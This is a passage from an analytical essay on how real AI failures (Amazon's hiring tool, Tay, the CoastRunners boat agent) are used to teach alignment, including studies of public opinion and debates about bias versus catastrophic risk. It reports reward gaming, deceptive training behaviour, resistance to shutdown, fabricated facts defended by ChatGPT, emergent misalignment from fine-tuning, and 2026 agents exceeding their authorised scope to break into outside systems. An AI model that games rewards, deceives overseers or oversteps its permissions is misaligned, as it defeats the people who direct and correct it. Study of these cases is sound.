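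The incompetence reading explains some things that the continuity argument doesn't, such as why Amazon's models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. It also gives managers a useful rule, which is to find out whether a system works before relying on it. This is harder than it sounds because people given a job beyond their ability will usually say so and then learn, whereas an AI system will produce an answer anyway, as the security researcher Nicholas Carlini observed in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025). He thought this was already happening with software that screens tenants and job applicants, where the people it wrongly rejects can't find out why.

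However, the reading is weak as a forecast, and Carlini's own history shows why. In 2019 he went to a dinner about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to argue that the company's caution about it was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, so he was right, but he later wrote that he had been right "for the wrong reasons", because the model was too incompetent to hurt anyone. He came to see today's bad parole decisions and human extinction as points on one spectrum, separated by how capable the systems are. Shane's earthworm and the robots' trouble with doorknobs likewise described the AI of 2019, and later systems need not have the same limits.

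One can also hold both views. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) reports fairly broad agreement that language models could do significant harm, either because they aren't sophisticated enough or because they are sophisticated but hard to control.

### Competent at the wrong thing

Two of Shane's other principles already contain the usual reply to the incompetence reading. She writes that AI does not really understand the problem people want it to solve, but will do exactly what they tell it to, or at least try. A program can therefore be very good at acting on people's instructions with almost no grasp of what they want. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalizes this idea, holding that almost any level of intelligence, in the sense of skill at reaching goals, can go with almost any goal.

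Mitchell (2019) rejected this separation in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, a newspaper article about Russell's *Human Compatible*. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell doubted that a machine could have such vast abilities and no common sense. In her view, human intelligence is an integrated whole, and the emotions and social judgment that look like limitations may be part of what makes it general. She argued that a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives by living in human society and pick up common sense and values on the way. She admitted that she couldn't prove this.

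Her argument is strongest against the idea of a machine that misreads instructions as crudely as the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*. It is much weaker against the idea of a machine that, like a good con artist, understands what people want but pursues a different goal. The disagreement is about whether a generally intelligent machine must share human values or only understand them, and no chatbot or classifier from 2016 can settle that.

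The reply shows that failures of understanding in today's systems don't rule out dangerous competence in later ones, but it gives no reason to think that anybody will build dangerously competent systems.

### The boat that did better by not racing

The boat-racing program is a much better example of competence at the wrong thing. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), four months after Amodei used Google Photos to explain his interest in safety. The game, CoastRunners, awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course.

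The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It learned to steer in a large circle, timing its movements to knock the targets over just as they came back. On average it scored 20% more than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

A small calculation shows why this example suits the argument about capability. Suppose a normal race earns 100 points and a perfectly timed loop earns 120. An agent that catches 80% of the targets gets 96 points from looping, so it scores higher by racing. An agent that catches 90% gets 108, so it scores higher by abandoning the race. The reward is the same in both cases, but the more skilful agent behaves less as its designers wanted.

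*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a paper from the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, asks how common such traps are. It counts a proxy as safe, or "unhackable", only if doing better on the proxy can never mean doing worse on the true objective. With the numbers above, an agent that loops with probability *p* and otherwise finishes the race has these expected results:

expected score = 100 + 20*p*

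share of races finished = 1 − *p*

Each increase in *p* improves the score and worsens the racing, so the score is hackable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that when an agent can randomise freely among all possible strategies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant, giving the same reward whatever the agent does. When the agent has only a limited set of strategies, some useful unhackable pairs always exist.

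This is better support than any list of scandals for the claim that the gap comes from how engineers build learning systems, because engineers can rarely avoid proxies. Still, the theorem shows only that a harmful way to raise the score exists, and a particular program may never find it.

The flaw in the boat's reward was fixable. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, like the bicycle program's points for progress, and note that such rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". Under a potential-based reward, every position has a value, and an agent that moves receives the new position's value minus the old one's. If later rewards are not discounted, a boat that returns to its starting position receives a net shaping reward of zero.

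Clark and Amodei proposed other remedies. An agent could copy human players, who would mostly try to finish the race. It could also receive a little human feedback, or infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. They warned that this last approach could also go wrong, because an agent that had learned from racing games that driving off the road carries only a small penalty might assume the same where much more was at stake.

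The boat has two advantages over the news stories as a teaching example. It acts over many steps to exploit its score, and everyone can see what the reward was, while readers have to guess at Amazon's label. But the boat has no victims. Clark and Amodei called its behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, and a reader who wasn't already worried could reasonably dismiss it. The agent also sought nothing outside the lagoon and hid nothing, and it is poor evidence for self-preservation because it repeatedly caught fire.

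### Dung's argument from current failures

The philosopher Leonard Dung made a more careful attempt to reason from present failures to future ones in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023). His examples were the boat and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which at the time kept answering that 47 was larger than 64 and would produce racist remarks if a user asked it to pretend. He defined alignment in terms of a system's goals, but on his modest definition, a system has a goal if attributing one to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour.

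Dung had to rule out incompetence before drawing any lesson. A chess program that loses to mediocre players may have the goal of winning but play badly. He gave three reasons to think the boat and ChatGPT were different. First, the desired behaviour seemed no harder than what the systems already did, since joining a race is easier than finding the perfect loop. Second, less capable systems sometimes behave better, because they can't find the exploit or haven't learned a racist pattern in their training text. Third, a small change to a prompt, such as asking a language model to think step by step, can produce a much better answer, which suggests that the model already had the knowledge.

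The comparison with less capable systems is the most convincing of these, because a lack of skill can't explain a failure that appears only when skill increases. The argument from prompts is weaker because a model that writes out its intermediate steps can also do more computation, so the new prompt may add to its ability as well as reveal what it could already do. Dung conceded in a footnote that alignment and capability can't always be separated cleanly.

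His test gives mixed results for the older incidents. Ignoring the word "women's" is no harder than penalising it, so that part of Amazon's failure looks like misalignment, while the near-random recommendations look like incompetence. Tay could easily have been stopped from repeating a sentence, but it probably couldn't recognise which sentences were abusive. Google's classifier may have been unable to distinguish a dark-skinned face in poor light from an ape's.

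Dung concluded from his two cases that misalignment is hard to predict, sometimes hard to detect, and hard to fix, and that it doesn't depend on one training method. He also concluded that it makes systems less useful and that some degree of it is the default result of machine learning. He acknowledged that two cases can't be exhaustive. The claim about the default is especially hard to support with them, because he chose both as examples of failure.

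Dung then argued that greater capability makes several of these problems worse. If an AI wrote scientific papers that human experts could not understand, the experts would struggle to tell its real findings from made-up ones. A more capable system would find more ways to raise its reward without doing what people wanted. If people train a system by rating its answers, it learns to give answers they believe are true, and a capable enough system might do this by misleading them.

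Dung also expected new problems in AI that matches or exceeds people in many fields. Such a system might resist being switched off, and if it understood that it was in training, it might behave well until people could no longer stop it. The argument for catastrophe also depends on behaviour like this, which neither ChatGPT in early 2023 nor the boat showed. Dung based this part of his case on Bostrom's argument that self-preservation and power are useful for many goals, which Dung explicitly did not set out to evaluate. His evidence from real systems therefore supports the general continuity argument much better than it supports the catastrophic version.

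Dung also included reasons for optimism. Companies have less reason to deploy a misaligned system, since it is less useful, and a more capable model might learn more reliably from human feedback. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar point about incentives in 2023, predicting "huge pressures" from customers and regulators to get rid of unaligned AI. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* presents LeCun's view alongside an informal 2021 survey of AI safety researchers, whose estimates of serious risk from misalignment ranged from under 5% to over 95%. Dung concludes that if somebody builds general AI in the coming decades, aligning it might be very difficult.

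### Bad training that spreads

Tay still appears in teaching material as an early case of misalignment. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says that the bot internalised the language of internet trolls and repeated it unprompted, though Microsoft has never published enough about Tay's learning to confirm this. Researchers have since produced a similar process in far more capable models under controlled conditions.

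Betley and colleagues demonstrated this effect, emergent misalignment, in 2025. They took language models that already behaved acceptably and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a small set of examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also began to give toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. It didn't appear when the researchers used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational material. These comparisons suggest that the apparent purpose of the code mattered as well as its security holes.

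*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues extended the result to medical, financial and extreme-sports data. Fine-tuning isn't necessary. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put eight bad examples into a model's prompt and asked it 64 questions, repeating this with ten different sets of examples on each subject. When the examples appeared as demonstrations, 32.4% of the scored answers were misaligned for financial examples and 33.8% for sports, compared with 0.7% and 1.0% when the same assistant text appeared as documents. Presentation made a large difference, as it had with the educational code.

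*Position* (2026), a paper asking for stronger evidence in this field, reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on odd but harmless preferences. They asked each model each of eight questions 150 times and had another model grade the replies for coherence and alignment. After training on unusual aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned. After training on toilet humour and similar material, 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) were. An earlier study had found a rate of 4.0% after training on explicitly misaligned code, so a low rate need not mean that a model has learned malice from malicious examples.

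Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct the models almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour.

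Even so, emergent misalignment is better evidence than Tay that a narrow fault in training can have broad effects, because researchers controlled the data and compared alternatives. It also gives less reason to hope that general ability alone will keep a model's behaviour sensible. But most of these experiments measured what models wrote in reply to questions, which is only indirect evidence about whether they would seek resources or resist correction. Evidence about models' actions came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope and broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations.

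## What readers and the public take from such examples

Few people who read a popular book on AI check its argument premise by premise. They are more likely to remember that a chatbot turned racist, or that a company's software rated women lower, and perhaps to draw some conclusion about AI in general. To learn about alignment from the example, they also have to recognise it as a specification failure. Writers who fear a catastrophe usually also hope that readers will become more concerned about advanced AI.

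A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign one group to read about Amazon's tool or Tay and another to read an unrelated article. They could then ask both groups to explain an unfamiliar failure, such as the robot that cracks the mug, and to say how much advanced AI worries them. Three research teams have run experiments that resemble parts of this test, but none gave people a well-known bias or chatbot story and then checked whether they understood specification failure. Their results, like opinion polls and book reviews, are only indirect evidence about what such stories teach.

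### What two reviewers remembered

Reviews of Christian's *The Alignment Problem* show what some attentive readers noticed, but reviewers are a tiny and unrepresentative sample, since most people who buy a book never write about it.

Kirkus Reviews gives the bias cases about half of its short review and puts them first. It also gets the best-known one wrong. In the word2vec sum that produces "nurse", the review starts with "man" and subtracts "doctor", instead of the other way round. A toy version shows why the order matters. Suppose each word has two numbers, one for gender (1 for male, −1 for female) and one for medicine. In text that associates doctors with men, "doctor" might be (1, 1), "man" (1, 0) and "woman" (−1, 0):

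doctor − man + woman = (−1, 1)

man − doctor + woman = (−1, −1)

The first result is female and medical, so "nurse" is a natural match, while the second is female and the opposite of medical. The wrong order may be only a slip, because the review's next formula, which turns "shopkeeper" into "housewife", is in the right order. But a reader can evidently remember the offensive answer without remembering how the program got it.

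The review's discussion of Google Photos shows more about how the reviewer understood such examples. The reviewer quotes Jacky Alciné, the programmer whose photos the app mislabelled, as saying that the algorithm wasn't at fault because, in his words, "It did exactly what it was designed to do." That is very nearly the definition of a specification failure, but the reviewer takes him to mean that the algorithm was returning human biases. This is a reasonable moral, but it is about prejudice, and it would not lead anyone to expect trouble from a boat-racing program. The reviewer also mentions machines that learn by imitation or infer people's values, but not catastrophic risk.

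*Book Review*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, has nearly the opposite emphasis. Its writer looked for faults in the book but ended up calling it fantastic. The review notes that Christian starts with practical problems that are happening now, and discusses several of them. But it places the alignment problem itself in the later chapters, first in the difficulty of choosing rewards that produce the behaviour people want, and then in keeping a superintelligent machine from working around human interference. Both reviewers had read the same opening chapters, but their existing interests probably had a good deal to do with what they thought the book was about.

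The comments under that post show how hard it is to keep readers focused on the cause. The review had attributed the gorilla label to a shortage of Black people in the training data. One commenter linked to an article by a former technical lead at Google, who wrote that the system had also classified white people as dogs and seals, and that its training data had included people of all races. Another replied that the racial proportions in the data were still unknown, and that nobody had said how often each mistake occurred. A third argued, much as Russell had, that labelled pictures could never have taught the classifier which mistakes are worst.

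The argument then moved to whether journalists and activists apply a double standard to technology companies. One commenter brought up Tay, claiming that it could not learn at all and that the press had therefore got the story wrong. An example about a fictional cleaning robot wouldn't have led to that dispute. Incidents people know from the news are easier to notice, but readers may already have taken sides on them.

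### Algorithms seem more alike than people

People generalise from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more readily than from one person's failure to other people. Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested this in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), which reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. In the first study, 205 people read an article about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, which was true. Others read the same article with "a person" in place of "an algorithm".

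Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to moderate. The team found almost the same difference with other articles in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans (0.35) and among 202 people who had trained or worked in computing and high technology (0.34).

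Longoni and colleagues think people generalise from one algorithm to others because algorithms all seem alike. In a study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms as much more similar to one another than people doing the same work, by 0.96 standard deviations. The participants also took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and high scorers generalised about as much as low scorers.

The effect disappeared when the researchers added a note saying that different states use different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. Participants rated the second algorithm's likelihood of failure at 5.28 without the note and 4.64 with it, which was not reliably different from the 4.45 they gave a person. In another study, having a person make the final decision with the algorithm's help had a similar result.

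These studies are good but limited evidence about how people generalise from failures. Every participant read about a failure, so the studies show that an algorithm's mistakes count against other algorithms more than a person's mistakes count against other people. They don't show how much the story lowered anyone's opinion of algorithms, because there was no group that read nothing. The second algorithm also did the same job as the first, whereas a superintelligent machine would be very different from a benefits calculator in Kentucky.

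Participants also seem to have generalised for a different reason from the one alignment writers have in mind. Suppose ten contractors separately build hiring programs, and all ten train them on past hiring decisions. The programs may share no code, but they can all pick up the same bias, because they share a proxy label. Someone who understood this would want to know what the other states' algorithms were aiming at before feeling reassured. The note said nothing about that, yet it reassured people, which suggests that they had been reasoning from resemblance. (It did say that the algorithms had little in common, so their response was hardly foolish.)

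The practical lesson people drew was to avoid algorithms. In a study of 201 parents and pregnant women, those who had read about an algorithm's mistakes were less willing to apply for family benefits calculated by an algorithm than others were to apply for benefits calculated by a person, by about one point out of seven. A reader of *Weapons of Math Destruction* might well draw the same lesson.

Most of these failures were miscalculations, and readers may react differently to discrimination. Longoni and colleagues cite Bigman and colleagues, who found that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. A story about a biased algorithm could therefore considerably change what readers expect of other algorithms, while making them less angry than a story about a prejudiced manager would.

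What readers conclude from an AI's failure also depends on the task. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people judged AI by what is hard for humans. They inferred too much from its failures on tasks that people find easy and from its successes on tasks that people find difficult. People can easily tell a person from a gorilla, so a reader who judges this way will conclude from Google's error that the software is bad at everything. This exaggerates the incompetence reading and prepares the reader poorly for an argument about very capable machines.

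### A chatbot that sabotages its office

The algorithms in those studies made mistakes, whereas Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, looked at what happens when an AI appears to deliberately do something wicked. Participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, with an important deadline at work. In one version, the assistant downloads malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues get scolded for poor performance. In the other, it downloads ordinary software and gets on with its job.

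Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to do immoral things, and answered the same questions about a whole group. In the first study, with 720 people, the group was either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and the groups were AIs in general and humans in general.

| Group that people rated | After ordinary work | After sabotage | Change |
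|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first study, the change for chatbots was not reliably larger than the change for human assistants. In the second, one bad AI lowered people's opinion of all AIs, while one bad human had no detectable effect on their opinion of humans in general. This difference in how much opinions changed is the double standard in the paper's title, and it accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings that other factors didn't explain. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally.

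Unlike Longoni and colleagues, this team had a comparison group that read about no wrongdoing, so the table shows what the story changed. Its findings are also more relevant to Tay, because Tay was a chatbot that seemed to behave badly, and people who read about it may well have thought worse of AI in general as a result. But the team collected ratings right after the story and did not check whether the effect lasted. It also excluded 139 of the 866 people it recruited for the first study, and 182 of 866 for the second, because they gave incomplete answers or failed attention or comprehension checks. Those who remained may have been unusually careful readers.

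What these participants learned is the larger problem for a writer on alignment. The assistant in the story has a motive and acts on it. Piper used biased predictions for nearly the opposite purpose, to explain that a machine can do harm without turning against anyone. A reader who concludes from Tay that AIs are wicked has generalised further than anyone in the benefits studies and has misunderstood the cause.

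### Public concern before the Amazon story

In June 2018, four months before Reuters reported on Amazon's tool, Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 2,000 American adults about 13 problems that AI might cause, including biased hiring and loss of control. Each person saw five of the problems at random, so about 770 people saw each one. They estimated how likely each problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, and said how important it was for companies and governments to manage it.

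The hiring question described how algorithms trained on biased data can discriminate. A question on "value alignment" described systems that do what they are programmed to do but unintentionally go against their users' values, for example by physically harming people. A question on failures of critical systems mentioned accidents that could kill at least 10% of all humans.

Respondents thought privacy, surveillance, cyberattacks and digital manipulation were the most likely problems. They put hiring bias and value alignment in a middle group, about 7% less likely. They rated bias in criminal justice and an accident that kills a tenth of humanity about 5% below that group. On average, they rated each of the 13 problems between somewhat and very important.

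The public therefore did not divide these problems into believable present ones and far-fetched future ones. The two bias questions had nearly the same wording but ended up in different groups, and respondents considered biased sentencing software, which American courts were already using, no more likely to affect large numbers of people than an unprecedented disaster. Few respondents may have heard of COMPAS, or those who had may have reasoned that most people never come before a judge.

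Zhang and Dafoe note that the media had widely covered the top four problems at the time of the survey in June 2018. Facebook's chief executive had testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica data leak that April. This fits the idea that news stories help people notice a problem, though a single survey isn't enough to separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the problem itself. The survey also came too early to show whether the news about Amazon's tool that October changed anyone's mind.

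Respondents rated the accident that kills a tenth of humanity as slightly less important than value alignment, which was illustrated with an example of physical harm. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people rated the deadlier problem lower because they considered it improbable. If so, making a catastrophe seem more probable should also make it seem more important. Writers who made the continuity argument were trying to make catastrophe seem more probable by pointing to failures that had already happened.

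Knowing how AI systems work doesn't seem to lead people to worry mainly about bias or mainly about catastrophe. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared the public's ratings with those of AI and machine-learning researchers. The researchers gave significantly less importance than the public to hiring bias and value alignment, and slightly more to criminal justice bias and critical system failures. In this comparison, concern about bias had no consistent relationship with concern about catastrophe.

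### Headlines about extinction and about bias

Surveys like these only record opinions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tried to change them, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate dangers or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

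The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest, but participants had read only a few sentences.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm, which was higher to begin with. The best evidence for distraction comes from the second experiment, in which such headlines lowered ratings of how serious the impact of immediate harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten. But the team had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough that a few would look significant by chance, and after a correction for this the result just missed the usual threshold for significance. In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, the change was small, in the opposite direction and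 compatible with no effect.

This is the strongest of the studies on changing concern, because it was large and repeated its own tests. Based on its results, a chapter on extinction will probably not make readers care less about biased software. But the study measured individuals' opinions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

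For the teaching examples, it matters more whether stories of present harm make a catastrophe seem more likely. The people who read only about immediate dangers also rated existential risks, so their answers could show whether this happens. The article's main text focuses on the distraction claim and doesn't report that comparison, but Hoes and Gilardi's data are public, so someone else could make it.

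Discouragingly, their factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together, put ratings of immediate and existential risks into two separate groups. Someone who worried a lot about the first did not necessarily worry about the second. If most people already saw biased software and runaway machines as versions of one problem, their ratings of the two would probably be more closely correlated. Readers might still learn to see the connection from a book that explains it, which a headline is too short to do.

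### What machine-learning researchers liked

Writers also wanted to persuade specialists, many of whom thought long-term concerns were speculative. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns ran a pilot study with about 28 researchers, picked at random from those who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. Each researcher read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated each one on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

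The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. Their top choice was *More is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. They ranked Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI last, just behind Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard. Gates and Burns remarked that effective altruists tend to like both the talk and the essay. In their written comments, the researchers complained about philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fears, and said they wanted realism and empirical evidence.

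Incidents such as Tay and the gorilla label seem to meet those wishes, since they are real events rather than speculation. But this is a guess, because the study compared whole readings, not individual examples. Its ranking is also weakly supported. Everyone received the readings in the same order and could see who had written them, and a commenter calculated that the gap in liking between the top two, 5.7 against 5.4 out of seven, could easily be due to chance.

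Several commenters on the study made the more basic objection that researchers may have liked Steinhardt's posts because the posts barely mention alignment and so contained little to dispute. The same objection applies to the news stories. One commenter expected a typical researcher to read the posts and carry on as before, and another pointed out that an article with nothing about AI risk could have won. A third thought an uncontroversial start might still make people more receptive months later, after they had had time to work out the implications themselves.

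Gates acknowledged that they had no data on what researchers thought after reading different kinds of material. One commenter suggested dropping the question about agreement and asking people how much each piece had changed their mind.

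## The dispute over blurring present harms and catastrophic risk

Two groups of researchers have complained about linking present harm with catastrophic risk, for nearly opposite reasons. Some who study discrimination and surveillance think that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people whom automated systems are already hurting, and makes questions of power and law look like engineering faults. Some who fear a catastrophe worry that the public will come to think alignment means keeping chatbots polite. A writer can't answer both complaints in the same way, though people often treat them as one. Adding chapters on courts and employers would cover present harm more adequately, but it might also strengthen readers' belief that alignment is about unfair or offensive output.

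### Discrimination as an engineering fault

Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in the New York Times in 2016, the same month that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. She wrote that warnings from people like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called this hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples included the Google Photos error, Nikon camera software that thought Asian people were blinking, and Hewlett-Packard webcams that struggled with dark skin. Dario Amodei also used the Google Photos error as an example two months later.

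In closing lines that Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford remarked that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men. For them, she wrote, the biggest threat was perhaps an "artificially intelligent apex predator", but for people who already faced marginalization or bias, "the threats are here". Her point is a good reason to ask who sets research priorities, but it has no bearing on whether a very capable machine would be dangerous.

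That October, Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo published a longer argument in *Nature*, *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They had helped organise the White House workshops on AI that Conn watched that summer. They left worried about current uses of AI, because hospitals and courts were already using automated systems without an agreed way to assess the systems' lasting effects on people.

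Crawford and Calo thought the usual responses were useful but insufficient. One was "deploy and comply", in which a company releases a system and then does enough to avoid trouble with the press or the government. Their example was Google's fix for the gorilla label. They also put Google's proposed "red button", for stopping an AI that seemed to be getting out of control, in this category, though safety researchers would have considered it safety research. Another response was to ask likely users about their values before designing a product, but this usually assumes that somebody will build the product. Thought experiments about robot takeovers, meanwhile, had dominated public debate. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to add a "social-systems analysis" of a system's effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation.

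One of Crawford and Calo's cases shows how well their approach can fit with an engineer's diagnosis. In 2015 researchers described a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well for most patients, but it recommended sending people with asthma home, even though they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had "required further care". In alignment terms, those records were a proxy label for being in danger. Crawford and Calo would also examine the hospital guidelines and insurance policies that had shaped the records. An engineer would have to do some of that anyway, because repairing the label requires knowing about the intensive-care rule.

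Crawford and Calo's Chicago case is harder to treat as an engineering problem. Police there used an algorithm to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that this made those people more likely to be targets of police attention but did not reduce crime. An engineer could look for better data than police records, but even perfect predictions would not settle whether the police should have such a list or how somebody on it could object. Crawford and Calo also asked whether the police were using similar techniques to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

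These questions have no obvious place in the vocabulary of specifications, which covers only whether a system does what the person who decided to build it wanted. By that standard, the openly sexist employer's hiring program counts as aligned. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the same difference between two research traditions. Safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame institutions that build old inequalities into their systems, and ask whose interests the objective represents.

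Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a more aggressive version of Crawford's argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software, and accused corporate AI laboratories of using talk of extinction to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Part of their argument depends on a low opinion of the language models of 2023, which they compared to enormous Magic 8 Balls, but their point about regulators does not, because someone wrongly arrested needs a remedy whether or not a larger danger is real.

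None of these writers discusses books that use biased software to introduce alignment, so the charge that such books treat injured people as props extends their argument. The charge fits some works much better than others. Piper's explainer soon moves from misjudged defendants to programs that cheat at video games. But it would be odd to call Christian's book a distraction from present harm, since about a third of it is about systems that label and predict.

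A more serious objection to the teaching examples is that readers may think a better training objective would have been enough to prevent the harm. But a technical cause doesn't rule out a legal or political one, and Crawford gave both kinds. She named training photos of mostly white people as a cause of recognition errors. On COMPAS, she wrote in the New York Times that the company kept its formulas secret, so judges could do little to understand the scores. Changing the loss function would not have made the formulas available to them.

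### Alignment as politeness

Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, raised the other complaint in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, a post from soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. He treated alignment as a technical problem, defined by what a system's designer wants. He worked on it mainly because he saw a risk of around 10–20% of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction.

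Christiano accepted present-day examples and used two himself. He wrote that ChatGPT often made up facts and defended them when challenged, and that AI systems would say offensive things or help users break the law when the company that designed them didn't want them to. He also thought that applying alignment techniques to such systems was a good way to ground research. But he worried that companies would use the techniques to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive" products and present them as successes, and that people who found the products annoying might then turn against alignment itself.

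Under Christiano's definition, a company has solved its alignment problem if it wants a foul-mouthed chatbot and gets one, but not if its chatbot politely invents a fact and then defends it. If researchers solved the technical problem, each developer could decide whether its system should write sexual content or give political opinions, customers could choose among the systems, and legislators could set limits. Christiano had views on such decisions but did not consider them part of his work on alignment. He wanted to push for only one decision, that developers not deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

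A reader who learns about alignment from Tay could easily miss this distinction. Tay's tweets were a failure because Microsoft didn't want them, but they were also appalling in themselves, which is much more memorable. Someone who remembers only how offensive they were will probably think the solution is a chatbot that never offends anybody. The boat-racing program doesn't carry this risk, because a boat going in circles isn't morally shocking. But Christiano was writing about companies and their products, and did not mention popular books or Tay.

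The comments offered some early evidence of a backlash. One commenter wrote that Stability AI had delayed version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, its image generator, to retrain it without pornographic images, and that many users had decided to train their own models in response. The commenter knew of one person who had bought an expensive machine as a result. This is evidence that people dislike filters, but it doesn't show that they blamed alignment research for them. Another commenter did make that connection and complained that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Christiano replied that honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the work on ChatGPT than political correctness.

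Another commenter thought some of the anger might be reasonable, because if a few large companies build nearly all the capable systems, a technique for making AI do what its designer wants gives those companies a great deal of power. Christiano answered that people who dislike how AI empowers their opponents should push back on AI development rather than hope for machines that nobody can control. The commenter's concern was close to Crawford and Calo's question about who decides what a system is for, but it came from a reader of a site devoted largely to alignment.

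Casper also feared a catastrophe but disagreed with Christiano about where the backlash would come from. In his reply to the post, *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, he accepted Christiano's specific worry but thought it "empirically, overwhelmingly clear" that neglecting present problems did more damage. His evidence was several months of conversations with sympathetic outsiders who felt that the existential safety community had dismissed them. Those conversations are a reason to take the problem seriously, but they are not overwhelming evidence. Commenters suggested that the answer depends on the audience. One argued that the engineers building AI regard most people working on near-term safety as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", and that anyone who wants to influence those engineers should keep a clear distance from such people.

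In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) worried that the public would think AI safety was solely about extinction, and that people who doubted the extinction argument would then resist safety measures in general. This is nearly the reverse of Christiano's fear, but both misunderstandings could exist at once in different readers. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* combines doubts from both sides. It criticises the idea that alignment is a technical problem and questions whether techniques that companies develop for commercial products are suited to averting a catastrophe.

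### Reasons to teach the two together

Defenders of the teaching examples usually argue that present failures and feared ones share causes. Christian thought of fairness and safety as one project for the same reason. Casper gives practical examples. Good recommendation algorithms would need better ways to infer what people want, as opposed to what they seem to want, and safe self-driving cars would need better ways to detect and handle unfamiliar situations.

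The lessons Casper lists for discriminatory AI are legal. Societies would need laws that define harm and let people seek redress, and the resulting audits and bureaucracy might later slow the release of more dangerous systems. If he is right, a lesson about loss functions leaves out some of what biased software could teach people about preventing a catastrophe.

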